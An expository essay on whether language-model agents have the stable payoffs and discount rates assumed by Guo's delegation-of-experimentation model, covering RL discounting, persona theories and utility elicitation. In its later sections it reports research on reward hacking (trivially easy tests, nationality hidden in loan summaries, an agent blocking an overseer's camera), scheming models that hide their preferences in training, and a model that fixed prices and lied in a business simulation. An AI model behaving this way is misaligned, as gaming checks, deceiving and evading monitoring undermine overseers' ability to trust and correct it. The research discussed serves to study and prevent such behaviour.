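# Whether trained AI agents have the payoffs and discount rates that delegation theory assumes

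## How a delegation model describes its agent

In economics, delegation means that one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and leaves some of the decisions to it. Shareholders delegate to managers, voters to officials, and investors to brokers. The agent usually knows more about the task than the principal does and wants a slightly different outcome. Delegation theory studies how much freedom the principal should leave to such an agent. People now also hand long tasks to AI agents built on language models, and the theory is an obvious candidate for deciding how long to let one run. Whether it applies depends on how closely an AI agent resembles the agent in economists' models, which has fixed payoffs (the numbers a model uses to rank outcomes for a player) and a fixed degree of impatience, and which picks whatever serves it best.

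A research director can put a team on a project that may be worthless, or leave it on routine work that brings in a steady return. If the idea behind the project is sound, breakthroughs will come sooner or later. If it is unsound, none ever will, and the only way to find out is to work on it and wait. The team has looked into the idea and knows its chances better than the director does. The team would also want to continue longer than she would, because a breakthrough would make its members' careers, while for her it is one project among many. When should the work stop if no breakthrough has come, and who should decide?

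### The model

Guo (2016) models this situation and solves the model in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*. At every moment in continuous time, the agent divides its effort between two tasks. The safe task gives a player a steady payoff of s per unit of time. The risky task, the project, yields nothing until a success arrives, and each success is worth h. If the project is good, successes follow a Poisson process with an average rate of λ per unit of time, so the chance of a success in the next instant is the same however long the wait has been. If the project is bad, no success ever arrives. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a gambler has to keep putting money in to learn whether the machine pays.

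Both players discount the future at the same rate r, so that a payoff delayed by t counts for only e^(−rt) of its face value. They differ in how much they want the project. Guo measures this by the benefit-cost ratio,

η = (λh − s)/s,

which is what a player gains per unit of time from working on a good project, net of the safe return, relative to that safe return. Both players have a positive η, so if they knew whether the project was good they would agree on what to do. But the agent's ratio, ηₐ, is higher than the principal's, ηₚ. Guo, in the slides for *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, suggests reasons why it might be: the principal's resources are expensive, or the project is only one of her many responsibilities, or the agent gets a career out of it as well.

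The agent also starts with private information, its prior probability θ that the project is good. The principal knows only the distribution of θ. Both players see everything that happens afterward, namely what the agent works on and whether a success has occurred.

The model also assumes that the principal cannot pay the agent and can only restrict what it does, whereas *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contracts that can include payments. It gives her full commitment, meaning that she announces the rules at the start and cannot go back on them.

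### When each player would stop

Suppose the agent puts all its effort into the project and nothing happens. Silence is weak evidence that the project is bad, since a good one might have produced something by now, and the evidence mounts up. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, derive the speed of this from Bayes' rule. Over a short interval dt a good project stays silent with probability 1 − λdt and a bad one with certainty, so a player who began the interval with belief p ends it with

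p(1 − λdt) / (1 − p + p(1 − λdt)).

The probability p that the project is good falls by λp(1 − p)dt over a short interval dt without a success. The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to work with because they are multiplied by e^(−λt) after a time t without a success. Bad projects never succeed, so a single success raises p to 1.

A player deciding alone works on the project as long as belief stays above some cutoff p*, and quits for good on reaching it. To find the cutoff, weigh one more instant of work against what it costs. At belief p the project brings in pλh per unit of time on average, against s from the safe task, so the player gives up s − pλh. In return there is a chance of pλ per unit of time that a success arrives. After a success the player knows the project is good and earns λh − s more than the safe return for ever, a stream worth (λh − s)/r today. Cost and benefit balance at

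p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η),

which is the single-player cutoff of Cripps and colleagues in Guo's notation. Someone who wants the project more (a higher η) persists to a lower belief, and someone more impatient (a higher r) gives up at a higher one.

The stopping time τ is how long it takes, without a success, for belief to sink from θ to p*:

τ = (1/λ) [ ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + ln((λ + r)η/r) ].

Where the formula gives a negative number the player never starts.

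For example, let λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1. A good project then takes two units of time on average to produce its first success. The safe task yields 1 per unit of time to each player, and a success is worth 4 to the principal and 8 to the agent, so η is 1 for the principal and 3 for the agent. The agent's prior is θ = 0.5.

The principal's cutoff is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 1/7, or about 14%. The agent's is 0.1/(0.1 + 1.8) = 1/19, or about 5%. Starting from even odds, belief takes 2 ln 6 ≈ 3.58 units of time to fall to 1/7, and 2 ln 18 ≈ 5.78 to fall to 1/19. So if the principal shared the agent's prior, she would stop at 3.58, while the agent would continue until 5.78.

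The difference of 2.20 is a continuation bias, meaning that the agent wants to work past the point where the principal would stop. Its size is (1/λ) ln(ηₐ/ηₚ), here 2 ln 3. This does not depend on θ, so the agent wants the same 2.20 extra however optimistic it is, provided both would start the project. A good project has had its first success by time 3.58 with probability 5/6 and by 5.78 with probability 17/18, so the extra time produces a first success in one more good project out of nine. The agent considers that gain worth the lost safe return, but the principal does not. Neither is making a mistake. The agent's preference for continuing can be called strategic, because the agent values what further work might bring and chooses accordingly.

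Even the principal is more patient than she may look. If she cared only about the next instant, she would want a belief of at least s/(λh) = 1/2 before putting anything into the project, and she starts at 1/2. All of her 3.58 units are therefore an investment in learning about the project, which is why economists call such work experimentation.

### Why the principal cannot just ask

If the principal knew θ, she could order the agent to stop at the time she prefers. Suppose instead that she asks the agent for θ and promises to let it work for as long as she would want if the answer were true. An agent with θ = 0.5 that answers honestly gets a working time of 3.58. If it says 0.75, it gets 5.78, exactly what it wants. More optimistic answers get more time, so the agent overstates θ. Its best lie always multiplies the true odds by three, the ratio of the two η's, so an agent with θ = 0.25 claims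 0.5.

To say what the lie is worth, it helps to have the payoffs in a compact form. Guo shows that any way of running the project, however complicated, matters to the players only through two numbers. One is w₁, the discounted share of effort that goes into the project if it is good; the other, w₀, is the same share if it is bad. A player's gain over doing nothing but safe work is then

[θηw₁ − (1 − θ)w₀] × s.

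For the plan "work until τ, then quit unless there has been a success", w₁ = 1 − e^(−(λ+r)τ) and w₀ = 1 − e^(−rτ). In the base example, the agent gains 1.175 if it is honest and 1.234 if it lies, so it has no reason not to lie, though the difference is small. The lie reduces the principal's gain from 0.291 to 0.265.

A contract is incentive compatible if the agent does best for itself by reporting truthfully or by doing what the contract intends. Here that means that no agent, whatever its prior θ, gains by claiming some other prior θ′:

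θηₐw₁(θ) − (1 − θ)w₀(θ) ≥ θηₐw₁(θ′) − (1 − θ)w₀(θ′).

Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion of incentive compatibility in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award. The Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* explains the related revelation principle, under which a principal looking for the best contract need only consider those that ask the parties for their private information and make the truth their best answer. The principle does not depend on anyone being honest by nature, because the principal can achieve anything she could with an agent that lies to its own advantage by using a contract under which lying gains it nothing.

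### The cutoff rule

The resulting contract is simple. The agent decides when to stop, up to a limit, and must stop there if it has not had a success. There is a value θ* such that every agent with a prior up to θ* follows its own preferred plan, and every agent with a higher prior follows the plan that an agent at θ* would choose. The rule is incentive compatible because agents with priors up to θ* already get the plan they want, while those with higher priors want more time than the contract allows, and the limit is the closest available option.

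Where should the limit go? Guo places θ* at the lowest prior for which the agent's favourite plan coincides with the plan the principal would pick if all she knew was that the agent's prior is θ* or higher. Suppose that in the base example she considers all priors between 0 and 1 equally likely. Agents above θ* then have an average prior of (1 + θ*)/2, with odds of (1 + θ*)/(1 − θ*). Each player's favourite plan depends on the odds multiplied by η, so the two plans coincide when

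3 × θ*/(1 − θ*) = 1 × (1 + θ*)/(1 − θ*),

which gives θ* = 0.5. The agent of the base example happens to sit exactly at the threshold, and the limit is its own stopping time of 5.78.

| Agent's prior θ | Principal would stop at | Agent would stop at | Under the cutoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | never starts | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 1.89 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 0.50 | 3.58 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| 0.60 | 4.39 | 6.59 | 5.78 |
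| 0.75 | 5.78 | 7.98 | 5.78 |
| 0.90 | 7.98 | 10.18 | 5.78 |

Most agents experiment more than the principal would like, but the most optimistic experiment less. The dividing line in the example is θ = 0.75. An agent with a prior of 0.6 stops earlier than it would like but later than the principal would like. At 0.9, even the principal would want the agent to continue past the contract's limit, but she cannot give truly optimistic agents more time without also giving it to any agent willing to claim optimism.

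With all priors equally likely, the principal's average gain over safe work would be 0.354 if she could see θ. Under the cutoff rule it is 0.330, and if she left the agent entirely free it would be 0.329, so the limit adds almost nothing in this example. If she ignored the agent's knowledge and imposed a single stopping time on everyone, she would get at most 0.291. Nearly all the benefit of delegating comes from agents with poor prospects, who know it and quit early. The limit would add more if the agent were more biased.

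Guo proves that the cutoff rule is optimal, among all contracts without payments, on one condition about the distribution of priors. With f as its density, the condition is that

ηₐ/(ηₐ − ηₚ) ≥ (3θ − 1) − (f′(θ)/f(θ)) θ(1 − θ)

for every θ up to θ*. It can fail when the bias is large and high priors are much rarer than low ones. In the base example the left side is 1.5 and the right side never exceeds 0.5. The proof also covers contracts that do something cleverer than set a stopping time, such as rationing the agent's effort after a success. None of them does better. Caps of one kind or another are common in this literature, and *Delegation without Priors*, from 2026, contains a version in which *Delegation without Priors* (2026) makes the cap itself random.

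In practice, the rule sets a deadline that successes extend or remove. The principal tracks her own belief that the project is good, starting from θ* as if that were the agent's prior. The belief falls while there are no successes, and the deadline arrives when it reaches the agent's cutoff of 1/19. In the base example, a success raises the belief to 1 and removes the deadline. If bad projects also succeed occasionally, a success only extends it. For example, if a bad project had successes at a rate of 0.1, against 0.5 for a good one, each success would multiply the odds by five, and the odds would decay at a rate of 0.4 between successes, so one success would extend the deadline by (ln 5)/0.4, or about 4 units of time. Guo's business example is Google Wave, a heavily promoted product that Google cancelled in August 2010 because it had not reached the goal its executives had set.

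The cutoff rule is also time-consistent, meaning that the principal never wants to abandon it partway through. The model assumes she can commit fully, but this result shows that she doesn't need to. At time 3.58 in the base example, she would want to stop if she knew that θ was 0.5. But she knows only that agents with priors below 0.25 have already quit, so the one still working is probably fairly hopeful. Her belief that the project is good is therefore about 22%, well above her cutoff of 1/7. As time passes without a success, her belief falls, reaching 1/7 at the deadline, 5.78. If the agent quits before then, it does so at a belief of 1/19, which is below her cutoff, so she wants the project to end too.

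All of this depends on the direction of the agent's bias. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz 2016), a survey of the field, shows why with a simpler example. The right moment to act lies somewhere between 0 and 1, only the agent knows it, and the principal relies on the agent to tell her when to act. If the agent prefers to act 0.1 too late and the right moment is 0.3, it speaks up at 0.4. The principal can then infer that the right moment was 0.3, but it has passed, so the best she can do is act at once. If she has heard nothing by 0.9, she acts anyway, because the right moment must lie between 0.8 and 1 and 0.9 is the middle of that range. If the agent instead prefers to act 0.1 too early, it speaks up at 0.2, and the principal, who can now infer that the right moment is 0.3, waits until then. An agent that foresees this will not tell her the truth.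 Hörner and Skrzypacz note that the same thing happens in Guo's model: when the agent is biased towards stopping early, the optimal contract is no longer time-consistent, and the principal needs the power to bind herself.

### What the model assumes about the agent

The model asks four things of the agent, and a different part of the result rests on each.

1. Stable payoffs. The agent has one ηₐ, which stays put for the whole project, and the principal knows it. She needs the number to place the limit: with ηₐ = 3 it goes at 5.78, and with another value it would go elsewhere. The argument for time consistency needs ηₐ to stay above ηₚ as well.

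2. A stable discount rate. Both stopping times contain r. Halve it to 0.05 and the agent of the base example works until 6.99; double it to 0.2 and it stops at 4.70. Because r is constant, the stopping time that the agent would choose at the outset is still the one it wants when the moment comes. An agent whose impatience changed along the way would keep revising its plan, and one whose r differed from the principal's would disagree with her even if their η's were equal.

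3. Optimisation. The agent updates its belief correctly and takes the best option that its payoffs and the rules allow. This is why an agent with a prior of 0.1 gives up after 1.39 units with nobody telling it to. The advantage of the cutoff rule over a compulsory stopping time, 0.330 against 0.291, depends on agents doing this.

4. Truthful reports only when they pay. The agent has no attachment to honesty as such. The limit on optimists, and the good projects lost to it, follow from this assumption. A principal whose agent told her θ regardless could simply ask, set her own preferred time for each answer, and collect the full 0.354.

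A language-model agent is made quite differently from anything in this list. In pretraining, a developer trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of work and behaviour. This usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader such as an automatic test or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour that training scores as one unit, such as one attempt at fixing a bug, from the first command to the last. The trained model is still a program that takes in text and produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in software that carries out the commands it writes, such as running code or opening a web page,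 and feeds the results back to it as new text, repeatedly until the task ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term AI agents for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

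## What training puts into a language-model agent

Guo's model takes the agent's benefit-cost ratio and discount rate as given. For a language model, we can look for their origin in training. Pretraining teaches the network to continue text by all kinds of people, patient and impatient, so there is no obvious reason for it to end up with one person's payoffs. If the finished agent has stable payoffs and a stable discount rate, post-training probably supplied them, either by rewarding some behaviours over others or by fixing the character the model plays.

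### Rewards and the discount factor

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical way to train an agent on long tasks. The model takes a series of turns and then gives an answer, and the whole sequence receives a single reward of 1 or 0.

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), runs the same task several times and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. All the turns of an attempt share one score, as Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM*, so training makes everything the model did in the successful attempts more likely. Ten turns of pointless checking before a right answer are reinforced as much as the turn that found it.

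Time enters through the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The return from step t, which is the quantity training tries to raise, is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

With a single reward R at the end of T steps, the discounted return at step t is γ^(T−t−1)R. This is the same arithmetic economists use, so the base example's r = 0.1 corresponds to a γ of e^(−0.1), about 0.905, per unit of time. However, one can't simply read an agent's impatience off the γ in a developer's settings.

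Developers nearly always set the discount factor, γ, to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason: developers don't want to penalise long answers relative to short ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training chatbots, adds that chatbot training episodes are short. Many developers apply GRPO to agents by treating a whole interaction as one action, and Liu and colleagues note that this fixes γ at 1 as a side effect. One exception is *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reports that training with γ below 1 produced shorter answers at matching accuracy.

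Read as a preference, γ = 1 means r = 0, and then Guo's formula has no finite stopping time. As r shrinks, the cutoff p* falls towards zero and the agent never gives up. Training episodes do end, however. Consider an agent that maximised its undiscounted total over an episode of length T. It would weigh one more instant of work as before, except that a success would pay off only for the time remaining, T − t. That remaining time takes the place of 1/r, and the cutoff becomes

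p*(t) = 1 / (1 + η + λη(T − t)).

With an η of 3 and a prior of 0.5, this agent stops at 4.77 in an episode of 10 units, at 6.32 in one of 20 and at 9.86 in one of 100. Its payoffs are the same in all three, but it looks more patient in a longer episode because there is more left to gain.

Even this gives the training reward too much credit, because a single 1 or 0 at the end has no counterpart to the safe task. An attempt scores 0 whether it quits on turn 5 or fails on turn 50. In the base example, the chance of at least one success by time τ is 0.5(1 − e^(−0.5τ)), which is 42% at the principal's stopping time of 3.58, 47% at the agent's 5.78, and keeps rising towards 50%. The reward therefore gives no reason to stop before the episode's limit. A γ below 1 doesn't change this, because it makes a late success worth less than an early one but still more than none.

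An agent has a reason to stop only if continuing has a downside, and developers often add one by hand. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes ThinkPrune, a method that gives zero reward to any response over a length limit and keeps tightening the limit, and DAPO, which subtracts more reward the further a response runs over. So an agent's tendency to stop may depend a good deal on how its developers chose to penalize length.

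### Why γ is not the agent's patience

In training, γ sets how much credit earlier steps get for a later reward. If only the last of 20 steps brings a reward, the first step gets about 1.4% of it with γ = 0.8 and about 83% with γ = 0.99. *Back to the Definition* (2026), one of the exceptions to γ = 1, compares values in this range. Moving from 0.8 to 0.99 raised the score from 95.6 to 96.9 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to the paper, low values can leave the early steps with too little signal to learn from. A developer who raises γ for that reason is trying to help the agent learn its early steps, not deciding how patient it should be.

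The separation between the objective's discount factor and the algorithm's predates language models. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) states its problem without discounting but puts a discount factor, γ, into the algorithm because ignoring distant effects makes the estimates less noisy, though it adds some bias. In economics, the discount factor describes what somebody prefers, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to axioms that Tjalling Koopmans laid down in 1960. The survey notes that reinforcement learning often treats it as a setting for the user to tune.

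γ can still leave a mark on behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. With smaller values of γ the model used fewer turns, and it approached the best possible average of about 5.6, which only halving the range each time can achieve. An observer might call that agent impatient. What it acquired, though, was a good way of guessing numbers. Running it afterwards involves no γ, and its skill at the game is no evidence of whether it would take a smaller payment today over a larger one next month. Measuring that takes different experiments.

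### How far ahead the pressure reaches

If γ does not set the agent's horizon, the episode may. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a study of whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two senses of "episode". In the usual sense, an episode is any natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode, which is the one that matters for the model's aims, is the span of time after an action over which training actively pushes the model to care about consequences. A training run that lasts from January to July cannot have an incentivized episode longer than six months, because no update to the network depended on anything that happened later. The incentivized episode may well be much shorter.

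The incentivized episode can differ from what developers call an episode. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training teaches it to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even if the developers call each day an episode. Krueger and colleagues ran this test on simple agents in 2020. Plain policy-gradient training, the family GRPO belongs to, taught them to take the point. Q-learning sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time, although both methods were set to ignore later days. Picking the best of many trained agents at the end can also reward earlier sacrifices. The length of the incentivized episode therefore depends on the details of the training process, but with the common methods, the training pressure can end when scoring ends.

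Training cannot directly shape how a model weighs consequences that arrive after the last reward, because those consequences cannot affect the update. A model that ignored all of them would receive the same corrections as one that gave them weight but behaved identically.

A model may still care about what happens after the period in which training rewards it. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. "Get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins, ever" can earn the same reward, and training might produce the longer aim because it is simpler, or because nothing in training distinguished the two. Carlsmith suspects that goals have no time limits by default. For example, a model that has learned to solve a maths problem in five minutes may still care about the solution when the time is up. Training does discourage the longer aim if pursuing it reduces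 reward. A model that spent its five minutes writing to people around the world, urging somebody to solve the problem this century, would score badly. Developers can also deliberately tempt a model to give up reward for later results and train it not to, though this works less well if the model understands it is in training and can hide what it would prefer.

The discount rate r is defined per unit of time, but Carlsmith points out that a model may measure time in tokens, turns or clicks, because its training limited those. A month's gap between two of a user's messages uses up none of them. An agent that had learned to economise on turns might therefore look impatient within a session but be indifferent to the month's delay.

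### Training for one step at a time

What would happen if developers made the incentivized episode as short as possible? Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried it. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that need several steps to set up. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises

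r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where E is the expected value. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops everything after the current step, which amounts to γ = 0, and adds a judgment of that step:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

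They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so that poor code passed. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and better on proper ones that the researchers had held back.
- **Loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone. Given the same figures, it described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
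- **Blocks.** In a small grid world an agent had to push one block into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the episode when a block went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view first and scored twice. The MONA agent did not.

Only the optimisation in MONA is short-sighted. The agent can still carry out a long plan, because the overseer approves of steps that will be useful later. If the principal of the base example gave the approval and shared the agent's belief about the project, she would approve of more work until that belief fell to 1/7. Training would push the agent to stop at 3.58, as she would want, and its behaviour would reflect her discount rate, r = 0.1, even though that rate appears nowhere in the algorithm.

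This holds only while the approval is a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the loan decision, the hidden signals came back. The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, and it gives up good strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognise as good, which is one reason they advised against using it on the systems of 2025. They also note that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee removing the behaviour. If developers have given the model a "character", it might pursue a hack that this training never encouraged.

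### The character the model plays

That caveat requires a theory of what such a character is, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one. Predicting text well requires modelling the people in it, so a pretrained network learns to simulate an enormous cast of characters, or personas. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, anyone who wants to predict what an AI assistant will do should ask what the Assistant is like, as they would with a character in a novel.

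The best evidence comes from cases where training changed behavior it didn't target. Researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, and the models began to talk about harming people. The same training had no such effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of person would say such things. Somebody who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, and somebody who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Evidence from inside GPT-4o supports this explanation, since the internal feature that most strongly controls the shift to malicious behavior is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text.

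Most of these explanations were made after the results were known, and some could have fit other results too. Much real insecure code is written by careless programmers who mean no harm, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly after training on such code. The bird-name result is harder to explain without the theory.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They ask whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant character, and describe a range of answers. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims. In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona suits some trained purpose. For instance, a network trained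 to keep users engaged could keep switching to the most engaging persona, even if none of its personas had engagement as a goal.

There are reasons to expect that the character accounts for most of the agent's behaviour. A second mechanism for pursuing goals would add little to a network that can already simulate people pursuing them, and developers mostly reward what a helpful person would do. But reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour without any characters, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch, and heavier post-training makes more room for this. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues saw no sign that the character was becoming a worse guide to behaviour that year.

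One of their experiments doesn't fit either extreme well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model strongly prefers and one it strongly avoids, and let it continue the user's words. In one version, it wrote the result leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the result leading to the avoided task 1% of the time. The pattern held across many variants, while the underlying pretrained network typically gave each side a probability of about half. Something like the Assistant's preference had affected what the model wrote for the user. A shoggoth with the Assistant's preferences would produce this result, but so would an operating system that lets the main character's traits affect everything it writes.

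A persona must also be stable if it is to supply the stable payoffs of an economic model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how stable the Assistant persona is in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. The difference between its average activity as the Assistant and its average activity in the roles gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how Assistant-like the model is at any moment. Much the same axis exists in models that have only been pretrained, where it separates helpful professionals from more spiritual characters, so post-training seems to have selected a position within a range of personas that the models had already learned.

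They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted where the model would be next (explaining 53% to 77% of the variation) but only weakly predicted how far it would move from its previous position. Models further from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful questions. When the researchers held the activity within its normal range, harmful responses to prompts designed to change the persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability.

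This is fairly reassuring for delegated work, most of which resembles coding more than therapy. But the conversations were short compared with a task that takes an agent all day. And if the latest message so strongly affects the persona's position, an agent's payoffs may depend on what it has just read, whereas Guo's ηₐ stays constant for the whole project.

### Which of these is the agent?

In Guo's model, one party has the private information, receives the payoffs, does the work and stays until the end. A language-model system divides these roles. Suppose a company gives the base example's research project to an AI agent.

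The private prior θ belongs to the running instance, meaning one execution of the model with the text it has accumulated. That instance has read the files and seen the early results, and a fresh instance of the same network would not share its belief. The running instance also decides when to stop, so a cutoff rule would apply to it. But Guo's agent wants to continue partly for its career, and an instance may end with the task. It has no career unless something of it carries over to the next instance, and whether anything does is a question about identity as much as about time.

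The network lasts longer, and it is what training changes, but it makes an awkward party to a contract. The company may run hundreds of instances at once, with some doing the work and another checking it. If the payoff belonged to the network, the workers and the checker would share it. The network has no payoff if it only runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program. If it is a shoggoth, with goals of its own behind the Assistant, its payoff is the one that matters, and asking the Assistant about its preferences would be a poor way to learn that payoff.

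A persona is a better candidate for a stable ηₐ because it recurs in every instance and has preferences that researchers can at least try to measure. But the user's instructions can override much of it. In one simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. If instructions supply the payoffs, a careful principal could write her own ηₚ into them, and Guo's conflict of interest would disappear. Any remaining continuation bias would have to come from the persona or from training.

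The most workable choice is probably to treat the instance as the agent, with beliefs from its context and payoffs from the persona as modified by the instructions. A delegation model can use such an agent, but ηₐ then describes a particular combination of model, prompt and task. A principal who has learned it for one combination cannot assume it holds for another.

### A goal, a set of traits or a habit

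Suppose the company's agent works until 5.78, but the principal would have stopped at 3.58. Training could have produced the extra 2.20 in different ways.

Training may have left the model with a goal. The agent then values success, estimates its chances and continues while that seems worthwhile, which is the strategic preference in Guo's model. Alternatively, the Assistant may be a diligent character that doesn't give up easily. The same diligence should then show up in other work, and should weaken when something pulls the model out of character. Or training may have rewarded continuing in similar situations until the model formed a continuation habit, which would not depend on the value of success.

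All of these fit the original observation equally well. They part company when something changes.

| Change to the base example | If it is a goal | If it is a trait | If it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success is worth 4 to the agent, not 8 | Stops at 3.58 | Stops somewhat earlier, as a diligent person might | Still stops at 5.78 |
| The agent's prior is 0.1, not 0.5 | Stops at 1.39 | Stops earlier if the character is sensible as well as diligent | Still stops at 5.78 |
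| The prompt casts the model as someone easygoing | No change | Stops earlier | Little change |
| The same project comes in an unfamiliar format | No change | No change | Could stop at almost any point |

Real models are likely to be less tidy. Carlsmith describes how a model might begin with "a tangled mess of local heuristics" and only later develop something like a coherent aim, if it ever does. Habits can also produce nearly the same behaviour as a goal. If training penalised wasted effort across a wide enough range of projects, the resulting habits would lead the model to stop at about the right time on all of them, and its behaviour would differ from that of a model with a goal only on a project unlike any of those. A reward given at the end of an episode cannot distinguish habits from goals, because a model that continues out of habit earns the same score as one that continues for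 a reason.

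## Whether models' choices fit stable payoffs

Researchers may be able to tell from an agent's choices whether it has payoffs, even though its training doesn't settle the question. They give a trained model many decisions to make and check whether one set of payoffs could have produced all the choices it makes. Economists have long tested people this way, and much of the mathematics carries over to models.

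### Fitting a utility to choices

The usual experiment shows a model two options, A and B, asks which it prefers, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of pairs. A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, so researchers fit a formula that predicts how often it will pick each option. In Thurstone's version, the value of an option x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ_x, following a normal distribution with variance σ_x². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

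Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry version gives each option a single number u, and the chance becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−(u_x − u_y))).

If one option is 1 higher than another on this scale, the model chooses it 73% of the time. If it is 2 higher, the model chooses it 88% of the time. The fitted numbers are the model's elicited utility.

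A utility can be fitted even to nonsense answers, so researchers hold back some of the pairs and check how many of those choices the fitted utility predicts. They also count cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No fixed payoffs can produce a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce one in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. A model that always picked the option with the shorter description would hardly ever produce one, so a low rate shows little beyond consistency.

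Economists use the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, to test whether purchases under a budget fit stable preferences. An agent that buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the first at least as much. GARP requires that if a chain of such choices ranks bundle X at least as high as bundle Y, the agent never buys Y when X would have cost less.

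For example, suppose an agent has 5 credits a day to spend on computing hours and datasets. On Monday an hour costs 1 credit and a dataset costs 2, and the agent buys one hour and two datasets. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys two hours and one dataset. On each day it could have bought the other day's bundle for 4 credits, so its choices imply that it preferred Monday's bundle on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. This violates GARP, and no fixed payoffs that rise with the amount of each good can explain both purchases.

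The economist Sydney Afriat proved that any finite set of budget choices that satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) fits some utility function. Usually it fits many. The main studies of language models use menus without prices, so they look for cycles and similar inconsistencies instead.

### What models say they prefer and what they choose to do

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) started the current line of work with *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. A Thurstone utility predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of outcome triples showed cyclic preferences.

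Some of their other tests come closer to testing what delegation theory assumes. Guo's agent weighs a success by its probability, and larger models similarly valued a 50% chance of $100 at closer to the average of its two outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing situations by where they were likely to lead. A strategic preference for continuing would require this, since continuing is worth something only for what may come of it. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so it didn't appear just because the formula was flexible enough to fit anything.

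Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data explains this. If so, post-training may not be the main source of a model's payoffs.

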